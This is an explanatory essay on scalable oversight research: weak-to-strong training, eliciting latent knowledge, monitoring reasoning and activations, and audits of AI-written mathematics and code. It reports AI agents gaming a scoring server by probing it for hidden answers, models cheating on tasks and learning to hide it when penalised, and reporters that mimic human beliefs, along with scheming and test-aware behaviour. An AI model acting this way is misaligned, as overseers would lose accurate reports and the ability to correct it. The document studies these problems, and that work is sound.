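In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much more accurate a model can be than the labels it learns from. They reasoned that a strong model trained on a great deal of text may already represent whether an answer is right. If so, the supervisor only has to indicate which of the model's abilities to use, without teaching it anything new.

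They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do, which they called the strong ceiling. Their measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

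If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student (the large model trained on the supervisor's labels) 78% and the ceiling 90%, the score is 18/30, or 0.6. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes didn't lower the student's accuracy. A high score doesn't make the student reliable, since the one in this example is still wrong 22% of the time.

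As in informed oversight, much depends on whether the model can predict the mistakes. If the mathematician mislabels 20% of proofs at random, a student that can recognise valid proofs best predicts her labels by always answering correctly, so it recovers the whole gap. If she instead mislabels exactly the 20% of proofs that open with a diagram, the rule that best predicts her labels includes her mistake, and a student that learns this rule recovers none of the gap.

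Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in training computation by a factor of up to about ten million. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker and close to nothing when it was much weaker. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. This result is the most relevant to oversight, because RLHF usually takes its reward from such predictions.

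Simple changes helped on some tasks. One rewarded the student during training for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Another trained a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. This improved results on chess and helped slightly on the language tasks in early trials, but did not improve preference prediction.

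The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about five percentage points more of the performance gap, but finding that moment requires correct answers. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones.

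That last result may not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that a future model may have learned so much about people that it can imitate human mistakes more easily than these students could imitate a small model's. Their models had also been trained on human-written text that shows human-level performance on such tasks, so knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to bring out.

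*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers theoretical support for the view that the supervisor still matters. It derives bounds on the student's error and finds that the main limits come from the supervisor's own quality and the training objective. It also proves that, for one class of tasks and under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the supervisor by at least as much as they disagree. An overseer could measure that disagreement without an answer key, but she would still need reason to believe the assumptions hold.

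### Methods that AI agents devised

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to use AI agents to find better methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The main task was again to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 for about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, shared its findings on a forum, and could send predictions to a server that returned a score.

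*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes one of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78 and treats the supervisor's label as fallible evidence. The method estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on examples of a given kind and combines the label with the strong model's own prediction. Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, the supervisor prefers B, and the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples. The odds for A fall from 4 to 4 × 0.4/0.6, or about 2.7, so the corrected label gives A a 73% chance. The strong model then trains on the corrected labels, and the method uses its new predictions to correct the labels again.

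The agents' best method also worked on two sets of tasks they hadn't used to develop it, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Another method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but reduced performance in coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial judgments, which were much worse for code.

The researchers tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, and gained only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the strong model's opinions poorly because they asked it only for a one-word choice. One trial of one method is weak evidence about whether the approach can work on large models, but so far the 0.97 score comes only from two small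 ones.

The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. In coding, the agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but they disqualified the entries they caught. They could do this because they still understood the agents' methods.

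Even honest entries benefited from unlimited scoring, because an agent could keep whatever happened to do well on the test questions. The results in mathematics and coding are therefore better evidence than the score of 0.97. Every score also depended on an answer key. Anthropic chose the problem because it has one objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. Anthropic has since had Claude train models against public benchmarks for common alignment failures, and this work also needs a trustworthy measure.

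### Why a model may report what a person would believe

If a model knows something its overseer doesn't, the obvious approach is to train it to answer questions honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this may fail. They wrote their report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to align powerful AI systems.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video people would like. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but the system could predict it only if its calculations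 somehow reflected the tampering.

A developer could add a "reporter" to the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. She would train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer and hope that it stayed honest in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match as long as people are right, but differ when the camera shows a diamond that is gone. If people make any mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces them.

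Translating the system's knowledge into human concepts may be difficult even for an honest reporter. A person thinks of the diamond as inside or outside the vault, while the system might only track what is at each point in space. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

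Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal that uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. However, a reporter could also earn that reward by basing its answers on an irrelevant difference between the two situations.

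Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of the problem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is what the agent considers most likely. They point out that an agent can know more than a person even when both see the same data. For example, a drone and its operator may receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone can interpret them. The mathematician looking at a proof she can't follow is in the same position as the operator.

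The first result is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a way that an agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally will give the answers the evaluator would consider correct. The second result assumes an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, it may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

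The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. In practice, training favours some patterns over others, since neural networks tend to learn simpler ones first, and honest reporting might be the simpler pattern. The theorem also does not rule out methods that look inside the agent. However, it understates the difficulty in one respect, because it assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so nothing needs translating.

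*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tries to influence which pattern a model learns. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator, including any flaws. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and s points for wrongly accepting one, where s was between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. When tested with a label for an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the model wrongly accepted answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels, although three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect.

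The experiment was easier than the problem it represents. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer got a higher reward than accepting it, so honesty was rewarded over half the range of s and the model only had to extend a rule it had seen. An overseer who never recognises a certain kind of error can't supply examples like these or describe a flaw she doesn't know she has. In a second experiment, on political articles, the model scored 82.0% for even-handedness before training on biased examples. After that training, it scored 49.8% without the method and 64.8% with it.

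### Reading the model's reasoning and activations

An overseer can also look for evidence of what led to an answer. Carlsmith argues that if she could see that a model was really trying to do what she asked, she could trust its output even if she couldn't check it. The most accessible evidence is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. For example, a model might write that lemma 12 probably fails but that the grader is unlikely to notice, which would give the mathematician the fact she lacks.

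Reading the model's written reasoning works only if the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor, so developers can't count on such reasoning staying as useful as models improve. Rewarding the text itself would also be risky, because the model could learn to write reasoning that only looks acceptable.

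Asking a model how confident it is can be informative. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then compared that belief with a single probability that the model stated. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the inferred belief's power to predict the model's other responses. For weak models, it predicted them much less well. The result shows that strong models are consistent, which makes asking worthwhile, but a model that always reported what people would believe could be just as consistent.

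A model's internal activations may reveal more. Harris and colleagues cite earlier studies that used them to predict whether a statement was true, even when the text was misleading. A method that scored 0.93 in the Anthropic experiment included one such technique. The technique shows the strong model each pair of replies in both orders and searches its activations for a pattern that consistently favours the same reply. The search needs no labels, but it doesn't show which side of the pattern means "better", so the agents chose the side that matched the weak supervisor's choice on most examples.

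At that step, the supervisor only had to be right more often than wrong. But other properties pass the same test. The reply a person would prefer also stays the same when the two replies are swapped, so the pattern might track human opinion instead of quality. In the experiment, the answer key would have exposed a large difference between opinion and quality, but the mathematician has no such key for her hardest proofs.

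### Estimating behaviour from the parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is currently trying to predict what a model will do by analysing its parameters, without relying on its answers. ARC hopes to estimate how likely a model is to do something catastrophic and then train the model to reduce that estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one researcher's account of this programme.

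Ordinary testing is poor at measuring rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million uses, a developer who runs 100,000 random tests has about a 99% chance of seeing no failure. A model that recognises tests could also behave well in them and badly elsewhere. ARC therefore wants "mechanistic" estimates, which don't rely on unobserved behaviour resembling observed behaviour.

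The researcher illustrates the difference with the task of estimating an average score for the numbers up to 2^30, roughly a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, for a total score of 40. A sampling estimate assumes that the remaining numbers follow the same pattern and gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the argument that the two cases should be about equally common and that one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It therefore treats the unchecked numbers as averaging zero and gives 40/2^30, which is practically zero. The true average is also very close to zero. If the starting argument were wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be far off, and ARC would look for a further argument to correct it.

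ARC's Matching Sampling Principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. For simple networks with random parameters, ARC has an estimator that tracks activation statistics from layer to layer and needs less computation than running the network on many random inputs.

Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack. The estimator would need a description of that structure, and finding it in the finished network may be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's workings could be hidden in its parameters in the same way, inspecting the parameters would not reveal them. ARC plans to avoid this problem by watching the training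 process and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

According to the same account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding and using structure, and the researcher would take continued failure as a serious warning sign. ARC has also done little concrete work on the kinds of input that real users supply. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the programme closest to the mathematician's problem. It would flag an output that scores well for the wrong reasons, such as a proof she accepts only because its gap is hidden. Nobody has yet stated this hope as a precise conjecture. The programme addresses the limits of testing more directly than the other approaches do, but it hasn't yet produced anything an overseer can use.

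### Where a trusted judge is still needed

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes an order in which approaches like these could be combined. Developers first get a model to follow instructions on "safe inputs", where it could not successfully go rogue, which requires accurate evaluations. They then check that it isn't faking good behaviour on those inputs, study how its behaviour generalizes until they can be confident about its behaviour in dangerous cases, and give it instructions that rule out going rogue. Carlsmith leaves open whether scalable oversight can supply the accurate evaluations needed for the first step. On this view, using what the model knows reduces the number of cases a judge has to get right, but a judge is still needed for the rest.

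These methods differ in how much they need from the judge. Training an honest reporter requires cases in which people make no mistakes that it could learn to copy. Weak-to-strong training tolerates many mistakes as long as the student can't predict them, but checking whether it worked still requires correct answers. Searching for consistent patterns in activations needs the least from the judge, who only has to be right more often than wrong, but it also requires evidence that the pattern corresponds to the truth. ARC's estimator would need a mathematical definition of which outputs are good or catastrophic, rather than someone to judge individual outputs. The researcher considers this definition the most neglected part of the programme.

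The mathematician could first try these methods on theorems whose proofs a computer can check. If a reporter or a pattern in the activations identified the false proofs among them, she would have some reason to use it on proofs written in prose. She would still be relying on the model to behave the same way on both kinds of proof, even when it can tell which ones anyone can check.

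## What the use of AI systems in 2025 and 2026 shows

Researchers decide how far the model is ahead of its overseer in an experiment, but nobody sets that gap in ordinary use. People who supervise AI systems at work may already have lost their advantage. In November 2025, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people could still understand what models did by reviewing it directly. Some transcripts were so long and complex that help from another model was very useful, but he attributed this to how much the models were doing, not to any step that people couldn't follow. He added that misbehaviour was easy to recognise because misaligned models put their reasoning in writing.

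Leike, who left OpenAI and now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, took a similar view in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He wrote that alignment researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what models produced. But Anthropic's model Claude was by then reading most of the transcripts. Anthropic's best measure of a model's behaviour was an automated audit, in which one model tries to get the model under test to misbehave in a scenario such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges the transcript. Leike called this measure very imperfect but useful.

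*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. He thinks human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models drive. A colleague who posts as "roon" wrote that they have no real choice but to ask another copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first copy produced. He said people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

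These are remarks by individuals, not measurements. They are also compatible with Hubinger's view, since people can stop reading code they would have understood. To tell whether overseers have lost their advantage, we have to distinguish cases where there is too much output to read from cases where the output is too hard to understand.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can sometimes check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

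Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI mathematics manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and accepted that some of the results without a Lean proof could be wrong.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's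 *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit caught it.

Any mathematician can recognise a wrong sign once they look at the line that contains it. The error therefore suggests that nobody had read the paper closely enough before its release, not that the argument was beyond human understanding. The amount of material makes close reading difficult, as even the summaries fill about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant. Only one of the 30 had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

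Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but nobody knows how many had been checked by then, so the error rate is unknown. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

Under the acceptance formula, the more problems the model fails to solve, the larger the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. In a hypothetical case where the model solved only 320 of the 4,000 problems and wrote wrong solutions to the rest, checks that passed 90% of the correct solutions and 2% of the wrong ones would still leave about a fifth of the published results wrong.

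Some manuscripts may also be too hard to follow. Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But poor writing can make even an ordinary argument impossible to follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so bad that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Until someone rewrites such a paper clearly, readers can't easily tell whether the ideas or the writing made it hard to understand.

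### What a proof checker settles

A Lean proof consists of a formal statement and a series of steps. Unless it has a bug, the small program that checks the proof accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already checked. The program doesn't need to understand why the proof works, so it doesn't matter how much cleverer the prover is than its readers. Among tasks that are easier to check than to do, this is about the most favourable to an overseer.

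Models can now do much of the translation into Lean. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more hours to formalise and verify the solution. The mathematician with a hundred prose proofs could ask a model to formalise each one and accept only those that pass Lean's check. She would lose the correct proofs that the model can't translate. There may be many of these, since more than half of OpenAI's main results still lacked a Lean proof when OpenAI released them.

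People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author claims. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a careless formal statement about subtraction can be true in Lean when the intended one is false. Lean can also list any axioms the author added and any gaps left in the proof, but someone has to read the list. These checks take far less work than reading the proof, and a mathematician can often do them without understanding it.

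The written paper can also differ from the proof that the computer checked. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the check supports the theorem but doesn't show whether the paper's argument is sound.

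A correct proof may not be new, either. Each of the ten results in OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had a Lean certificate, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Only people who knew that literature could notice. This is a mild form of the plagiarism example from the informed oversight problem.

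Experts also want to understand results that a computer has already checked. In late October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain problems. It published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Inc. Russia reports that three complexity theorists are examining the work anyway. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999.

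Another October result concerns Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies modern particle physics. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. A person checking ten pages a day would need almost four months to read it once.

When a theorem has a Lean proof, mathematicians no longer need to know more than the model to establish that it is true. But this depends on a precise statement of what counts as success. Nobody can write such a statement for a good research plan or a safe model, so overseers must rely on prose arguments and their own judgement in those cases.

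### Too much to read, or too hard to follow

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before models produce work that experts can't understand. They tested whether this has begun by studying public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that others can review before anyone adopts them, and compared the first quarter of 2024 with three later quarters, the last ending in June 2026.

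The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the last quarter than in the first. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes where the researchers found signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The share of changes reviewed by at least one other person held steady at about 80% for those without signs of AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs, but this gap disappears if each contributor counts equally.

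Review rates were worse for 42 accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed fewer than half of those changes in the last three quarters, compared with about half in early 2024.

About three times as much code, with 36% to 46% as many comments per line, comes to slightly more comments in total than before. This suggests that reviewers kept up their effort but spread it over more code. The calculation is rough and only weak evidence, because it combines a median over contributors with a rate over all reviewed changes. AI-written code may also need fewer comments per line, because it is wordier or has fewer of the kinds of faults reviewers mention. Bodkin and colleagues treat their figures as a sign of reduced attention, not as proof that anyone understands less.

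Adding copies or AI assistants is a natural solution when an overseer has too much work to review. If she could judge any one change herself, she can delegate the reading, spot-check the reports and measure how often her assistants miss something. These methods work less well when the work is too difficult for her, because she can't spot-check a report on work she doesn't understand.

There is little evidence that AI systems' work has already become too difficult for overseers to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written those papers could still judge the agents' work, and they rejected it. However, they had already worked on the questions themselves, which put them in a much better position than an ordinary reviewer.

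METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, show a different problem, which is that there is no settled way to infer what a model can do from attempts in which it cheated. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the length of task that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was 11 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The evaluators knew about the cheating, so the gap doesn't come from work they couldn't follow.

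### Testing whether people still understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the overseers instead of the output. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models. The people responsible for it then have to explain it at short notice, in a meeting like a thesis defence. They may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. The auditors ask what they understood when they approved the work, so anything they learned while preparing for the audit shouldn't count.

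At least one person must understand each important part of the design, the code and the process in depth. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything.

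Auditing a small sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a share f of all projects would fail, and auditors pick n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditors need to check 17 to have a 99% chance of finding one that fails, and if only 5% would fail, they need to check 90 for the same chance.

No company has tried such audits, and the grading rules have never been tested on a real case. An audit could usefully show that people have lost track of their own work, but it can't restore their advantage over the model. Someone may also understand everything a model told them about a design and still miss a flaw that the model left out of its explanation. The proposal therefore suits cases where the problem is the volume of work, and people could understand it if they took the time.

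The same paper claims that there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols to train or supervise the models it deploys, but it gives no survey to support this. Whether the claim is right depends on what counts as a protocol.

Statements from Anthropic researchers fit the claim for procedures such as debate and iterated amplification. Hubinger, who described Anthropic's reliance on human review, added in late 2025 that models were only then becoming capable enough for ideas about scalable oversight to start working. Leike wrote two months later that his team had spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard tasks without clear criteria and hadn't made much progress. Neither described using debate or an amplified tree of copies to decide rewards for a released model. But companies don't publish everything they do, so the lack of documents is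 weak evidence that these procedures weren't used.

The claim is wrong if amplification is taken in the wider sense of giving overseers AI help. Anthropic uses automated audits to guide changes to its models. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that before late 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to monitor other models' written reasoning and to spot attempted misuse. Training that uses a model instead of a person as the rater dates back to 2022. Companies rely on amplified overseers, but they haven't published evidence that those overseers stay reliable on work that people couldn't have judged themselves.

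### Handing alignment research to AI systems

Many researchers hope that if people can't work out how to oversee systems far more capable than themselves, AI systems can do that research for them, as Anthropic's agents did on a small scale for weak-to-strong training. People would then have to judge whether the AI systems' research was right.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Irving, who helped to devise debate, describes a programme in which each generation of agents helps to produce a safety assessment of the next. The assessment estimates how likely the next model is to be covertly pursuing aims of its own. The paper argues that such a programme could go catastrophically wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage anything.

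Producing that estimate involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can test whether a model is honest in an experiment, but they then have to judge how well the result predicts its behaviour once it has real power. They can't check this by giving a possibly dangerous model that power. In physics, experiments and a better theory eventually overturned belief in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't count on such a correction, because people might deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovered the mistake.

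People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those made by AI agents to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Later, the agents' arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

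Their most distinctive point is about how to combine results. In an invented example, a model is initially as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each report that it isn't. Each paper had a 30% chance of reporting this even if the model were scheming. If the papers' errors are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 170,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rely on the same false assumption and would report no scheming either way, it falls only to about 1 in 11. A reviewer who treats the errors as independent could therefore underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of about 15,000, even after checking that each paper is accurate about its own uncertainty.

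Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing forms of scalable oversight handle this well. In debate, a judge can trace a dispute to a single step because the claim rests on a chain of deductions. A safety assessment rests on many uncertain results that may fail together, and no single step settles it. Some of the smaller questions would also remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Splitting the work helps only if those questions are easier for people to get right than the original one, and the paper leaves open how often they are.

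A few months earlier, Leike had argued for automating alignment research. In his view, people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only have to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He argued that they will be able to read and understand its work because alignment is their own field. Success in many parts of the work can also be measured, for example by the share of the performance gap that weak-to-strong training recovers. Agents could make up for a lack of good judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments several times.

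Speed is another reason to automate safety research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that if AI labour speeds up the development of more capable models while safety research depends on a small number of slow humans, they probably won't have enough time. Hubinger agrees that automating the research is a very good plan, but he thinks people will still have to do much of the hard part, and may have to solve some of it to align the automated researcher.

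Leike's argument is strong for a single piece of work at about human level, because a researcher can read one experiment and see whether it makes sense. It is weaker for the programme as a whole, because repeating an experiment removes chance errors but not an assumption that every copy of the agent shares. A commenter on Leike's post added that the agent's judgement isn't confined to a few tasks that people could check separately. An agent that writes routine code also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody can review all of those choices.

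The two sides disagree less about what to do than this suggests. Bowkis and colleagues want agents that perform reliably on tasks people can't judge well, and they name scalable oversight and generalisation from easier tasks as the main candidates for training them. Leike acknowledges that progress on such tasks has been slight. He is betting that alignment research depends on them less than it seems to, and that people can work around the rest.

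### Mistakes that nobody finds

Christiano, who first proposed iterated amplification, gave his assessment of current approaches in November 2026. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, but was speaking for himself. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview on Patel's podcast, summarises his view that better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Amplification was meant to supply better graders. Christiano also puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down, so the period in which these methods help may be short.

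In lectures the same month, Christiano said that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly, so a drop in detected cheating is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer catches 60 cases of cheating, trains the model against them, and then catches 6 in the same number of tasks. The same records could mean that cheating fell from 100 cases to 10 and she caught 60% both times, or that the model only learned to hide it and she now catches 6% of 100 cases.

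Leike is more hopeful about the same evidence. He reports that models became much better behaved over 2025 by Anthropic's automated audits, and that other tests and users' impressions are consistent with this. That consistency does not rule out a kind of misbehaviour that all these sources missed. Anthropic also looked inside one model, Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate how much better it behaved because it recognised tests, and concluded that this played a fairly minor part. That is better evidence than behaviour alone, though it comes from a model whose output people could still read.

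In his talk on supervising hard tasks, Leike said a good test of oversight should use tasks that come from the real world, are too difficult for people to judge directly, and have right answers that can be known in some way. Real use meets at most the first two conditions. If people can't judge an output and nothing else settles whether it is right, their approvals and rejections don't show how often they are wrong.

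Reviewers can estimate some of what they miss by comparing notes. Suppose one person finds 20 errors in a set of manuscripts, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second person has caught half of the errors on the first list. If the two worked independently, the second person's 15 errors are probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. They have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. But the estimate covers only the kinds of errors that either of them could have found. If the manuscripts also contain 50 errors that neither can recognise, the lists and the estimate stay the same.
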